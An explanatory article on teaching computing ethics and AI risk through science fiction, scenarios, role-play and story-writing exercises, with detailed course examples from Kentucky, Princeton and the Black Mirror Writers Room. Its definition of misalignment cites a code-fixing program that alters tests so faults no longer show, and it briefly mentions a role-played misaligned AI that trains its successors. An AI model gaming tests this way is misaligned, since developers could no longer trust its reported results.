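# Science fiction and speculative scenarios as teaching tools in computing ethics and AI risk

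## What teaching with fiction means, and what critics object to

Some university teachers use science fiction to teach computing students about ethics, and some teachers of AI safety use invented futures to teach about advanced AI. At Simmons University in Boston, first-year students who plan to become engineers take their first programming course alongside a writing course in which much of the reading is science fiction. The students work in semester-long teams, and each team applies one ethical theory to every text. They regroup for the daily discussions, so a student who read a story as a question about duties has to explain that reading to one who read it as a question about harms and benefits. *Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes this class and five others at universities in the United States and Canada.

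In all six, the teacher gives students an invented situation and asks them to reason from it about real technology. Students are supposed to gain what is usually called moral imagination, the ability to notice an ethical problem, see it from other people's positions and picture the effects of a choice. Burton and colleagues want this because nobody can predict which problems today's students will meet at work in fifteen years, so a list of right answers would go out of date.

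The theories the Simmons teams use are ethical frameworks, which are general theories for describing and judging a situation. Suppose a company wants software that reads its employees' email and predicts who is about to resign. A utilitarian, who believes the right choice does the most good overall, adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, including the employees. A deontologist, who focuses on duties and rights, asks whether the company may read the messages at all, even if doing so would bring some good. A virtue ethicist, who focuses on character, asks whether a fair and honest manager would want this software, and what sort of manager someone would become after using it for years. A communitarian, who starts from the shared life of a group, asks what the monitoring does to the workplace. Students can use all four frameworks to describe the situation before anyone tries to decide what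 the company should do.

The common alternative to a story is a case study, in which students analyse a short real or invented situation already framed as a problem. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which puts philosophers into ordinary computer science courses, uses case studies. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine learning course in which students discussed whether an employer was discriminating if its hiring procedure had a sound business rationale but produced outcomes that tracked applicants' race. The students did not have to find that question for themselves, and this is Burton and colleagues' objection to case studies. They argue that noticing a problem is one of the hardest parts of ethics, and that the framing lets students skip it. In a story, the characters have jobs, plans and unrelated worries, and the ethical problem comes up among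 them.

The contrast between case studies and fiction is real but a little overstated. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that a good case study can keep some of the messiness of real situations, and a story is less surprising when students read it in an ethics textbook with reflection questions attached. Their other argument for fiction applies even when a story doesn't surprise students. Many students arrive with fixed opinions about war or elections, and a story that moves the same conflict to an unfamiliar place can get them to discuss the conflict instead of their side of it.

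### Reading, writing, studying a scenario, playing a role

"Teaching with fiction" covers four activities that ask quite different things of students.

The most familiar is reading or watching published fiction. The plot is fixed, someone else wrote it, and the student's work is interpretation. Jordan and Silva (2019), in *Building an Argument for the Use of Science Fiction in HCI Education*, listed eight courses at five American universities that drew on science fiction in some way, among them a robotics seminar for first-year students at Emory University and a course at the University of Virginia on biotechnology and the Frankenstein myth. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines.)

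Students can also write the fiction, which requires them to decide who gets hurt and how, rather than only notice it in someone else's story. In science fiction prototyping, they write a short story around a real technology to explore its consequences before anyone builds it or uses it widely. Design fiction is a looser term for an invented product, document or story from a possible future, made to provoke discussion of a technology, such as the user manual for a memory implant or a school's privacy policy from 2045. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) treats inventing a story as a different exercise from reflecting on an existing one, though the two go well together.

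A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, offered more for analysis than for entertainment. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. Scenarios look like fiction, but their writers, unlike novelists, claim that something like this could really happen, so readers can fairly ask how likely each step is.

Scenarios about advanced AI are usually about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a program that is supposed to fix faulty code might instead alter the tests so that the faults no longer show, which is mostly a nuisance. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Misalignment could cause such a catastrophe, but people could also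 cause one using a system that did exactly what they told it to do.

The last activity is the tabletop exercise, a guided role-play in which participants act for governments, companies or others as a scenario unfolds. Players work under time pressure and, according to *Rehearsing the Future*, each decision carries consequences. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the misaligned AI in an exercise that the *AI 2027* team ran. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and his character grew more capable with each round, including at training its successors. Adler points out in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the method is limited because a real superintelligence would probably come up with better plans than his.

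Teachers mix these activities. At Carleton University in Ottawa, students read a story, write about it and discuss it, and then groups take on roles from the story and argue from those positions in front of the class. The distinctions still matter for judging evidence, because a finding about people who watched a film may not hold for people who spent an afternoon playing a head of state.

The idea of teaching with speculative fiction predates the courses discussed here. Jordan and Silva quote a 1979 essay that recommended it to teachers as a way of coping with the future. The best-documented cases in computing begin in 2011, when Kohno and Johnson reported using science fiction prototyping in an undergraduate security course at the University of Washington. The University of Kentucky's course on science fiction and computer ethics began in 2013. The Black Mirror Writers Room, devised by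 Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, followed in 2018. In this exercise, students invent an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, whose stories take current technologies a step further and show them going wrong. By November of that year, Boing Boing (2018) was recommending Fiesler's essay on teaching with speculative fiction.

Role-play about advanced AI dates from about the same time. The exercise Intelligence Rising began in a free-form version in 2018. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) proposed a role-play game to train AI developers and policy staff and to explore possible futures. *AI 2027* appeared in 2025.

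### Why computing departments teach ethics, and who is supposed to do it

ABET, which accredits many computing degrees in the United States, expects graduates to be able to make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* also require programmes to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. The criteria list topics but leave the choice of courses to departments, so either a semester of science fiction or a few lectures on professional codes can count towards them. CSAB, the lead society for computing within ABET, reports that in July 2026 ABET's computing commission proposed a requirement to cover the responsible use of artificial intelligence. The proposal is open for comment, and a final decision is due in the fall of 2027.

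The ACM, the main professional society for computing, likewise includes "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" in most of the seventeen knowledge areas of its model curriculum (ACM, 2024).

Another reason, unrelated to rules, is that students who sincerely care about ethics can forget about it as soon as they start a technical design task. Grosz and colleagues saw this repeatedly in the Harvard courses that preceded Embedded EthiCS.

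Computer scientists have not always agreed that teaching ethics was their job. In 1994 the National Science Foundation funded ImpactCS, a project that brought together 25 experts to work out what computing students should learn about ethics and how. *Implementing a Tenth Strand in the CS Curriculum* (Martin, Huff and colleagues, 1996), published in the December issue of *Communications of the ACM*, proposed ethics and social impact as a new required area of study alongside the curriculum's existing nine. In April 1997 the magazine printed a hostile letter from two readers, Webster and Davis, who wrote that the most glaring problem was that the "proposed subject matter is not computer science". They found it hard to imagine a computer scientist teaching the suggested laboratory exercises, which included ranking candidates for organ transplants, debating and role-playing, and thought ethics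 could be left to philosophers and sociologists.

Project ImpactCS's *From Awareness to Action* replies that the letter's criteria would also largely exclude software engineering and human-computer interaction from computer science. It adds that computing professionals, like the physicists whom Einstein urged to discuss the morality of atomic weapons, have to face the problems that come with their work. This is a good answer on whether the subject belongs in the department, but a weaker one on whether the people there can teach it, which was the other half of the complaint. Fiesler retold the exchange about two decades later in How We Get To Next's *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*. She sided firmly with the project, but she too asked whether it was wise to hand ethics to computing instructors who might not know much about it.

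Most computing instructors in one survey felt able to teach ethics. In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 people who teach computing in higher education, nearly all in the United States. About 67 per cent felt confident that they could include ethics in their classes and 15 per cent did not, while 71.5 per cent rejected the idea that departments such as philosophy or sociology should teach it instead. Smith and colleagues warn that people who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to respond. Instructors can also feel confident without having training in ethics. One respondent wanted ethics in computing classes but worried that colleagues with no background in it would "do it poorly"; another, an expert on algorithms, preferred to leave moral philosophy to people who had studied it. In *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*,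 Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed twelve instructors who had used the Black Mirror exercise or something like it, and some of those with less training in ethics said they found it intimidating to discuss ethical issues in class.

Harvard's pilot brought in the expertise by putting philosophers into fourteen courses over three semesters. An easier solution is to ask less of the instructor. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that a teacher who has just proved a theorem should stop to ask the class a question about it and leave the ethical reasoning to the students. Fiction suits this approach because a class can argue for an hour about why a character did something without a lecture on Kant. The weakness is that somebody still has to notice when the argument has gone wrong.

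### Four objections

Even people who favour teaching with science fiction admit that it can mislead students. Jordan and Silva cite studies in which science fiction films changed students' understanding of scientific ideas, sometimes for the worse, and one in which a film's assumptions misled a class. Those studies concern science in general. Critics raise four separate objections to using science fiction to teach about AI, especially catastrophic AI risk.

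The dismissal objection is that fiction makes catastrophic AI risk seem too fanciful to take seriously. A student who knows the idea only from *The Terminator* may hear "loss of human control" in a lecture, picture an armed robot, and stop listening.

The alarm objection is that fiction sensationalises AI and leaves people more afraid than the evidence warrants. "Nosedive", an episode of *Black Mirror*, depicts a society where people's ratings of one another have extreme consequences, and a viewer might come away afraid of every app that uses ratings.

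The probability objection is that a vivid, detailed story feels more likely than it is, so it concerns judgement more than fear. A scenario in which a spy steals an AI model in March and a government takes over the laboratory in June cannot be more probable than the theft alone, but readers may well find the longer version more convincing.

Finally, critics object that stories of future catastrophe distract from harms AI causes now. If a seminar has one week for AI and spends it on a machine takeover, it has no time left for facial recognition software that works badly on people with dark skin.

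The dismissal and alarm objections predict opposite effects. Evidence that a film leaves its audience less worried about catastrophic AI risk supports the dismissal objection and counts against the alarm objection, and evidence that the audience comes out more frightened does the reverse. The two objections are hard to reconcile if they are about the same viewers, but both could be true of different viewers. A film that frightens someone with no technical background might persuade a machine learning engineer that the whole worry comes from Hollywood, and a survey that averaged the two would show almost no effect.

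Unlike the dismissal objection, the alarm objection also needs a premise about how much fear the evidence warrants. For someone who thinks the risk is large and widely neglected, a more frightened audience may simply be better informed. The distraction objection doesn't depend on any of this, because an imagined catastrophe can take up class time whether or not anyone believes in it.

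## The science fiction and computer ethics course and its textbook

In the spring of 2013 Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, offered a course called Science Fiction and Computer Ethics, and 29 students signed up. She developed it over the next few years with Emanuelle Burton, whose doctorate is in religion and literature, and Nicholas Mattei, another computer scientist. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei (2015) report in *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* that the course appealed to students partly because they could get credit for reading and watching things they enjoyed but no longer had time for.

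By 2018 the course had run five times at Kentucky and twice at the University of Illinois Chicago, and it followed a set order, which *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction* (Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, 2018) describes in detail. Students begin with a brief overview of the ethical frameworks and of two professional codes, one from the ACM and one from the IEEE, the engineers' society. They disagree about how useful the codes are, but nearly all conclude that a code alone would not get them through a hard decision at work. They spend the next several weeks on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, with one class per theory on a demanding philosophical reading and another on a short story, which they discuss in that theory's terms. They then turn to surveillance, social media and self-driving cars, again with stories. Two of the stories are about robots that look after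 parents with dementia, and the discussion usually spreads from the robots to the relationship between the parent and the child.

The theories come first because students arrive with one already. Most favour utilitarianism, perhaps because it looks like a computation, and they tend to do it badly. If the question is whether a factory should replace its workers with robots, they may count the owners, the shareholders and the customers who will pay less, and forget the workers, along with everyone who depends on the workers' wages. Burton and colleagues' remedy is to make students describe a situation in several different vocabularies before they judge it. Ahead of each story discussion, students write an "ethical description exercise", in which they answer roughly these questions using one assigned theory:

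1. What is the central ethical problem in the story?
2. What goods or harms are at stake, and why do they matter according to the theory?
3. Which characters can do something about the problem, and what puts them in that position?
4. What does one of these characters do, what else could they have done, and what would have been better?
5. What argument is the author making with the ending?

The course became a textbook, *Computing and Technology Ethics: Engaging through Science Fiction*, which MIT Press published in 2023. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei wrote it with Cory Siler, a doctoral student in computer science, and Sara-Jo Swiatek, who has a doctorate in ethics. It has an introduction, five chapters and an anthology of twelve stories by contemporary writers, including Ken Liu, Paolo Bacigalupi and Rebecca Roanhorse.

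The chapter on frameworks supplements the course's original three theories with communitarianism and newer approaches such as feminist ethics and the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do. The next chapter, on knowledge, covers topics including how automated systems become biased and whether "raw data" exists. Another covers personhood and privacy together, on the grounds that technology keeps changing how the two are related. The chapter after that, on technology and society, has sections on care, labour and public debate. The last chapter, on professional ethics, is the closest to a conventional course.

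Three devices connect the chapters to the stories. "Story points" in the chapters mark where a concept relates to a story, with two or three points per story. A "story frame" is a short introduction with reflection questions. Instructors also get a teaching guide for each story.

The 2018 article illustrates the method with a sample frame and guide for Ken Liu's "Here-and-Now". Aaron, a schoolboy, earns money by answering anonymous requests for information on a phone app. One day he recognises his father's number plate in a request, which his mother posted because she suspects an affair. In the frame, students consider whether it matters that requests are anonymous, and why the app's payments are called "bounties" and not fees. The guide recommends spending at least twenty to thirty minutes on Aaron himself before anyone discusses the app. It also lists details for the instructor to hold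 back until the class has settled on too tidy an explanation. One is that Aaron has often wondered why people want what they ask for, but has never wondered whether he should supply it until his own family is involved.

### A lesson on "The Machine Stops"

The original course regularly used E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", which dates from 1909 and so is not one of the anthology's contemporary stories. In the 2018 version, students read it during the weeks on virtue ethics, after a class on the theory. *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a separate 2016 teaching guide by Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, applies all three theories to the story.

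Students first read the story at home. Vashti lives alone in a small underground room where the Machine brings her food, light, music and a bed at the press of a button. She knows about a thousand people and sees nearly all of them only through the Machine. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, begs her to visit in person. She goes, and is horrified when an airship attendant touches her. Kuno tells her that he has found a way to the earth's surface and now faces expulsion from the Machine, which means death. She goes home and loses touch with him. Over the following years people begin to worship the Machine, and it begins to fail. The fruit goes mouldy and the bath water turns dirty. People complain, hear that a committee will receive their complaints, and eventually stop noticing the faults. Then the whole system collapses. Vashti finds Kuno among the dying, they touch,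 and a falling airship destroys the city. Kuno has told her that other people are still alive on the surface.

In the written exercise that follows, a student using virtue ethics might answer that the central problem is what sort of people the Machine's inhabitants have become. They stand to lose abilities such as walking any distance, bearing another person's touch, or following a thought for longer than one of Vashti's ten-minute lectures. Kuno can act because he has started to want those abilities back, and Vashti could have listened to him.

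In class the instructor lets students raise the issues themselves, but the guide offers three themes. The first is constant connection. Vashti switches off her contacts to speak to her son Kuno, and when she switches them back on three minutes later, the room fills with bells and voices. Burton and colleagues admit that it is hard to discuss the ethics of attention with students who are half absorbed in their phones, and they find it easier to start with Vashti. The second theme is dependence. Students work out which systems keep them alive and who runs them, starting with industrial food. They then imagine themselves as the builders and decide what they would want such a machine to do. The third theme is physical isolation, and here students discuss whether Vashti cares about Kuno. She taught him and crosses the world for him, but she cannot bring herself to touch him until he is bleeding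 to death.

The three theories highlight different aspects of this material. A utilitarian can at first defend the Machine because it meets everybody's needs efficiently, but it treats efficiency as the good to be maximised. It moves people across the world without their consent whenever a room falls vacant, and they hardly mind because every city is the same. Burton and colleagues read the story as a "fierce critique of utilitarian thinking", though they add that a utilitarian could blame the Machine's definition of "best" and keep the theory. That reply seems right, since a utilitarian who counted Kuno's misery, and the chance that the only system keeping everyone alive might break, would have good reason to object to the Machine.

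The class then turns to deontology, the ethics of duty. Vashti follows the rules in the Machine's book, under which the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth", while Kuno follows a law he finds in himself. Kant considers it a moral failure to obey someone else's rules without examining them, so on this reading Vashti is at fault even though she breaks no rule. The guide is less convincing when it contrasts the Machine's law with the "more truly universal power of sensual experience". Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a principle, which doesn't follow from the fact that everyone can feel a hand on their arm. An instructor who knows some Kant could build a good discussion around this difference, but one who doesn't might pass the mistake on to students.

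The story is most useful for teaching virtue ethics, which is presumably why the course uses it there. The inhabitants call behaviour "mechanical" when it is proper as well as legal. Kuno's early explorations are legal but not mechanical, and they disgust Vashti because years of living by the Machine's norms have trained even her senses. Kuno changes through practice. He walks up and down a railway platform until he is tired, and recovers a sense of near and far. With stronger muscles he can explore further, and exploring gives him new goals. A student who describes only laws or outcomes will probably miss this, because at first Kuno breaks no law and does nobody any good.

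The story ends with a city dying because the system it depended on has failed, but the discussion themes are all about how people live now. The collapse comes up mainly as proof that the Machine had limits. In this lesson, at least, a catastrophe story doesn't distract from present concerns. A teacher who wanted students to think seriously about the catastrophe itself would have to add that discussion.

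### Is a story better than a case study?

Burton and colleagues base their preference for stories on noticing, character and distance, but the preference is not strict. In an AIhub interview about *Computing and Technology Ethics* (2023), they said that case studies have their place, and the textbook refers to many. They have also called "The Machine Stops" a case study, and *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), which they wrote with other colleagues, presents two films as case studies for AI classes.

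Other teachers also worry about whether students learn to notice problems. Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, describe the traditional case as the history of a crash or system failure, which the class examines to find the decision that caused it. They think it unclear how far such cases teach students to recognise when they are about to make a similar decision themselves. Students reading Forster's story get more practice at this because nobody in it announces what is wrong. They have to choose among the mouldy fruit, the rule about parents and Vashti's request for euthanasia after a bad lecture.

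The textbook's story frames reduce this advantage somewhat. The frame for "Here-and-Now" opens with the statement that Aaron has to confront the question of how much information is worth, which still points students to the problem, though less than a case study would. Fiction also may not be the only way to leave the problem unmarked. A teacher could hand out a month of invented project emails, or an ordinary product specification, with the ethical problem buried in it and no questions attached. So the argument about noticing is a good argument against framing the problem in advance, but a weaker one for using science fiction.

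The argument from character has a similar weakness. People in case studies are usually featureless, so it is hard to learn from them why a decent engineer would go along with something bad. Burton and colleagues quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that what philosophers offer in place of literature "will not be life, but bad literature". This is a fair criticism of thin examples, but a memoir or a long piece of journalism also shows the motives and distractions of real people.

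Some teachers therefore use both true and invented narratives. The Computing Ethics Narratives project keeps a repository of hundreds of articles, podcasts and talks, along with literary sources and film clips selected by cinema studies staff and students, according to Bowdoin College's *Considering the “Why” and Not Just the “How” of Computer Science* (2021). The project aims to spread ethics through a whole computer science degree, according to its *About the Team* page, and it treats both kinds of narrative as ways for students to examine their own responsibilities and biases. *Using Narratives to Teach Responsible Computing in the U.S. and Nigeria* (Doore, Ogunyemi and colleagues, 2025), which Burton and colleagues point to, compares the outcomes of teaching with modules from this repository in the two countries.

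Distance is science fiction's best claim to do something that other narratives can't. Burton and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that readers care about the characters but are free of the jealousy and anger that distort their judgement in their own affairs. A strange setting can also make a familiar practice look odd again. But distance depends on the reader. A story about surveillance may remind one student of something they lived through while others treat it as a thought experiment, and what is remote in an American classroom may be familiar in a Nigerian one. Students also have to connect the stories back to computing, and one at Kentucky wrote that they "didn't really understand" how the readings "related to CS and the course content".

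A more serious reply to the whole argument is that authors also frame their material, and they can rig the outcome too. Forster wanted readers to reject the Machine, so he made it break. He could as easily have written a Machine that ran for ten thousand years, or a Kuno who climbed to the surface and found nothing there. Students who side with Kuno have learned what Forster thought about dependence on machines, but they have no new evidence about its effects. People who write case studies also know how the disaster ended and pick details accordingly, but the disaster did happen, and students can check the details.

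The fifth question in the description exercise, which asks what argument the author makes with the ending, partly addresses this problem because it gets students to see the ending as something an author chose. However, its instructions remind students that they are still describing and not arguing, so a student can get full marks for stating Forster's argument without saying what is wrong with it. It would help to then ask students what would have to be true for Vashti to be right.

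A writer can rig a story's outcome, and how much that matters depends on what the story is for. If students are practising how to notice a problem and describe it in several ways, a loaded ending does little harm and may even give them something to argue against. But if they come away with a view about how likely a technology is to end badly, that view comes from someone who made up the facts. Burton and colleagues mostly want students to get the practice, so their use of fiction is fairly easy to defend. Using stories to show what advanced AI will probably do is much harder to defend.

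### What six instructors report

Of the 29 students in the first Kentucky class, 22 filled in evaluations, and they rated the course's overall value at 3.9 out of 4. Each form had 22 questions, and only five answers across all the forms were below "agree". Burton and colleagues warned that the sample was small and said they would want results from other instructors and institutions.

In the 2026 report from six institutions, six instructors, three of whom co-wrote the textbook, describe their own classes. Carleton's course has an average teaching evaluation of 4.73 out of 5. At Tulane University in New Orleans, students gave the course materials and worksheets 4.6 out of 5 for helping them learn, and 35 of the 98 students who completed evaluations named the readings and worksheets as a strength of the course.

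Neither rating is much evidence of how well the fiction worked. The Tulane course was an introduction to computing and its history for 150 students, mostly from the liberal arts and business. It used the textbook for two weeks and covered one story, "Here-and-Now". At Carleton, students spend the second half of the course on debates and projects. Students in either place could have given a high rating whether they found the stories the best part or merely tolerable.

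Enrolment in the course at Kentucky rose from 45 to 115 because the department had started an undergraduate certificate in AI that requires an ethics class. In 2013, a student had asked the instructors not to make the class any bigger, because shy people would find it harder to speak.

At the University of Illinois Chicago, where the course is compulsory for computer science and data science students, about 75 per cent of them reported more empathy or compassion towards other people, either in a final reflection or in a course evaluation. One wrote, "many times I put myself in the position of the main character", and thought that this carried over to people in real life. Advocates of moral imagination hope for this effect, but students would expect their instructor to hope for it too, which may have influenced their answers. Students' reports of feeling more compassionate are also weak evidence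 that they behave more compassionately.

Even if the change is real, the stories may not have caused all of it. Many of the Illinois students credited interpreting the stories together, because classmates saw motives in a character that they themselves had missed. At the University of Michigan-Flint, where the class meets over Zoom, students must restate a partner's position and show they have understood it before criticising it. That is an excellent rule, and it would work just as well for discussing a case study or a newspaper article.

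At Kentucky, many students never read the textbook, although the library had paid for free access, but they did read the stories. This is the one piece of evidence that stories do something a textbook chapter doesn't, and the students may have read the stories only because the assignments required them.

A few Illinois students complained that the course was "too much like an English class", and some found both the textbook and the stories too hard to read comfortably. Many students there are not native speakers of English, and the instructor now assigns only eight to twelve pages per class and introduces the rest in discussion. The reading load is a real drawback of teaching with literature. A student who reads English slowly can manage a one-page case, but may spend so much effort following a twenty-page story that they have little left for its ethics.

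At Flint, the problem was graphic content. Some stories contain material that can distress students who have lived through abuse or confinement, and the setting doesn't give these students any protective distance from it. The instructor skipped scenes in class and wanted warnings before each story for students reading at home. He doesn't want to drop such stories, since a class can't understand a story about a sexual assault without discussing the assault.

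The first-year students at Simmons wanted a system that would tell them what was right and wrong, and disliked weighing one set of benefits and harms against another. By 2016 the Kentucky course had drawn a similar complaint, from someone who wanted the answers to the dilemmas. Any honest ethics course will disappoint students who want this. The Simmons students, at a college with a social justice mission, were also sometimes annoyed when a story contrived an ethical grey area. This second complaint is about the fiction, and it is sometimes a good one. An author can force balance onto a story as easily as a moral, so a student who refuses to see two sides to an injustice may be reading well.

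None of the six instructors compared the course with a case-study course, tested students before and after it, or followed them into their jobs. This is a serious gap by Burton and colleagues' own standard. In 2018 they imagined a student who gets every exam question right, then takes a job and ignores the ethical consequences of the work. They wrote that a course succeeds only if it prepares students to use what they know when doing so is inconvenient, and neither satisfaction scores nor essays can show that.

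Kopec, Magnani and colleagues make the same complaint about ethics modules in ordinary computing courses, writing that the modules' popularity has outpaced the evidence for them. The claim about noticing ethical problems would not be hard to test. One instructor could teach the same topic to two groups, using a story with one and a case study with the other. A few months later, the instructor could give everyone a routine design document containing an ethical problem, without hinting that ethics was involved. If more students in the story group raised the problem, that would be the best evidence yet for Burton and colleagues' claim.

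### First-year courses at Princeton and Stanford

Outside computing departments, some universities use science fiction to introduce first-year students to technology and its effects. In spring 2025, Mary Naydan taught a seminar at Princeton that ran from Ovid's Pygmalion to ChatGPT. According to Princeton CDH's *First-Year Students Explore AI Through the Lens of Speculative Fiction* (2025), from the university's digital humanities centre, students read *Frankenstein* and discussed who should be liable when a creation causes harm. They also trained a small image model to recognise yoga poses, and found that a model trained only on examples of the tree pose on the right leg had difficulty recognising it on the left. They had ChatGPT write an extra story for Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and criticised the result. The speculative fiction writers Ted Chiang and Nnedi Okorafor visited the class.

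Fictional AIs are usually characters with intentions and a voice, and readers can easily come to think of real software the same way. The practical work helps correct this, because it is harder to think of a model as a character after watching it fail on the mirror image of something it handles correctly.

One of Naydan's topics bears directly on catastrophic AI risk. Students studied what Asimov called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that AI will turn on its makers, and looked at how it shapes real debates, including the 2023 open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause in AI development. This history is worth knowing, but a student who connects the letter with *Frankenstein* may feel that they have answered it, even though a fear with a long literary past can still be justified. The dismissal objection would then apply even without stories about killer robots. Naydan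 most wanted students to remember a different point, though, that AI is not "objective, perfect, or neutral".

Ban Wang's Stanford course on utopia, dystopia and technology counts towards a first-year requirement in civic and liberal education. In spring 2024 it included Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" and the film *Ex Machina*. Wang teaches the idea of a "critical dystopia", a bad future that people can use to think about present trends and look for alternatives. He hopes students will see that they have some say in what happens.

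He seems to have succeeded with at least one student. Rishi Sadanandan told Stanford that he was "ready to change the future". He was struck by *Snowpiercer*, a film in which people put a coolant into the atmosphere to stop global warming and freeze the planet instead, and he concluded that people have to be careful because "all technology has positive and negative effects". That is true of every invention. To decide whether anyone should try cooling the real atmosphere, he would need to know how likely it is to freeze the planet, which he can't learn from the film.

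## Students inventing futures in security classes and the Black Mirror Writers Room

When students invent a future instead of reading "The Machine Stops", they, rather than Forster, have to decide what the technology does, who uses it and what goes wrong, and a teacher can ask them to defend each decision. Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and Brian David Johnson, a futurist at Intel, tried this in early 2010 in an optional security course for senior undergraduates. Their assignment used science fiction prototyping, which Johnson had developed to help engineers improve their designs. In Farsight's *How futurists use science fiction to model future threats*, Johnson calls this "science fiction thinking" and distinguishes it from science fiction, which mostly aims to entertain.

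Kohno and Johnson were trying to fill a gap in security training. Courses teach students to protect a system once somebody has recognised a threat, but a graduate who designs toys or medical implants may never suspect that anyone would attack one. The usual remedy is threat modelling, in which a team lists a system's possible attackers and works out what each could do. But a team does this only if it already suspects a problem, and it can still overlook how people will feel about the solution. For example, if a wireless medical implant needs a password, tattooing it on the patient's skin would keep the patient from losing it, but the tattoo could remind some patients of concentration camps. A student who had to write the scene in which a nurse explains the tattoo to an elderly patient would be more likely to notice this.

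Students worked in groups of about three, and each group chose a new technology that affected people's relationships and that somebody might want to attack. One of Kohno and Johnson's examples was a wireless glucose monitor for children with diabetes, which would let parents check the readings over the internet and call the school nurse. A parent might be controlling, a bug might make a healthy child seem in danger, and the child might want to hide the condition from friends or sneak a cookie.

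The groups then discussed the best and worst things that could happen, what mass adoption would mean, and how the technology would work in an average home. They set their stories in the near future so they could draw on current research, and gave the characters problems unrelated to the technology, since people in these futures would still fall in love and feel too lazy to take out the trash. Because Kohno and Johnson thought most of the learning happened during planning, students handed in an outline instead of a finished story. They also wrote two or three pages on what the process had taught them about security and how they would now design the technology.

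Johnson and Kohno, in *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, the original assignment sheet, illustrated the outline with one of Johnson's own stories. He took the idea from a real research paper, which explored whether some irrationality could help domestic robots adapt to complicated surroundings. The outline has five parts:

1. Act I introduces the people, the place and the technology. A company hires a roboticist, Simon Egerton, to find out why its asteroid mine is losing money.
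2. At Plot Point I, the technology does something unexpected. The robots have started going to church on Sundays.
3. Act II follows the consequences. Egerton finds only one human employee left at the mine. She tells him that the robots killed her former partner for snooping, and the next morning he finds his bodyguard murdered.
4. At Plot Point II, somebody learns what is going on. The robots aren't worshipping. Churchgoing is an irrational habit that helps them cope with a dangerous and complex place.
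5. Act III explores what follows. The robots now need the habit in order to work, and those on the company's moon base are building an amusement park.

Johnson drew practical questions from this, such as whether designers can limit a robot's irrationality and whether different robots need different levels of it. These are reasonable questions about the original research, even for a reader who finds the plot unbelievable.

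Kohno and Johnson concluded from student feedback and their own impressions that the assignment got students to think more broadly. One student called it "very informative, in addition to being fun and rewarding". Others were surprised to find so much creative writing in a senior computer science course, and learned the full details too late to drop it. Groups wrote about prosthetics, autonomous vehicles, nanotechnology and cameras embedded everywhere. Kohno and Johnson don't describe any security problem that a group discovered by writing its story, which would have been better evidence than enjoyment. They admit that an outline has room for only one or two issues. A group could spend weeks on the controlling parent and never think about the school, so they planned to try several short scenes in future courses.

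Design fiction gives students more freedom over form. *What Would You Do?* (Baumer, Berrill and colleagues, 2018) collects five short pieces in several genres, each raising ethical issues in its own way and accompanied by a statement from its author. Such statements would be useful in teaching because an invented manual or advertisement can leave a reader unsure what its author finds troubling. They may also help with marking. A security instructor can at least check whether the attack in an outline would work, but Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum note in *Evaluating Design Fiction* that it isn't clear what makes a piece of design fiction good or bad.

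### Writing an episode of Black Mirror

Casey Fiesler's Black Mirror Writers Room takes much less time than Kohno and Johnson's assignment. She described it in 2018 in How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror* and shared slides so that other teachers could run it. Johnson-Matthews's *Black Mirror Writer's Room* gives timings for a class at George Mason University in Virginia. Students spend about ten minutes thinking alone, then half an hour each on agreeing on a topic, developing a story and writing a pitch for the episode. They present the pitch the following week.

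One of the best recorded pitches came from an accessibility class that Robin Brewer taught at the University of Michigan. In the episode, which Brewer described to Klassen and Fiesler, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact does poorly in an interview run by an AI system, which ends up barring them from any job. The students' details are lost, but their idea is easy to work through step by step.

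The group starts with an existing technology, in this case software that scores job interviews. Brewer's students had been reading about AI and hiring, so they knew something about the technology before they began to exaggerate it.

The group then extends the scenario to a lifetime without work. Today an applicant who does badly with one employer's software can apply elsewhere, so the group has to imagine a link between employers. Perhaps one company sells the same software to all of them, or they share scores the way lenders share credit histories. Either change is small and has an obvious commercial motive, which makes the episode more unsettling than one about a malicious computer.

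Next, the group identifies the harm and works out how it happens. If the software treats eye contact as a sign of interest or honesty, it can give a low score to someone who makes little eye contact but could do the job well. This can happen without any malfunction, even if the company has evidence that its scores predict performance for most applicants.

A group may first discover the harm through its choice of main character. If the character is an applicant who makes eye contact easily, the software is convenient and the group has no harm to build an episode around. An engineer at the company might see only good average results. The harm is impossible to miss when the main character is the autistic applicant.

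At George Mason, a pitch has a title, a picture and 50 to 100 words, laid out like a Netflix episode listing, and students may give away the ending. A pitch for this story might read: "Dana can find a fault in a circuit board faster than anyone she trained with, but she can't keep her eyes on the camera for the interview software that every employer uses. Each rejection lowers the score that the next employer sees. She pays a coach to teach her to stare into the camera and gets offers, but her new employer wants her to keep staring."

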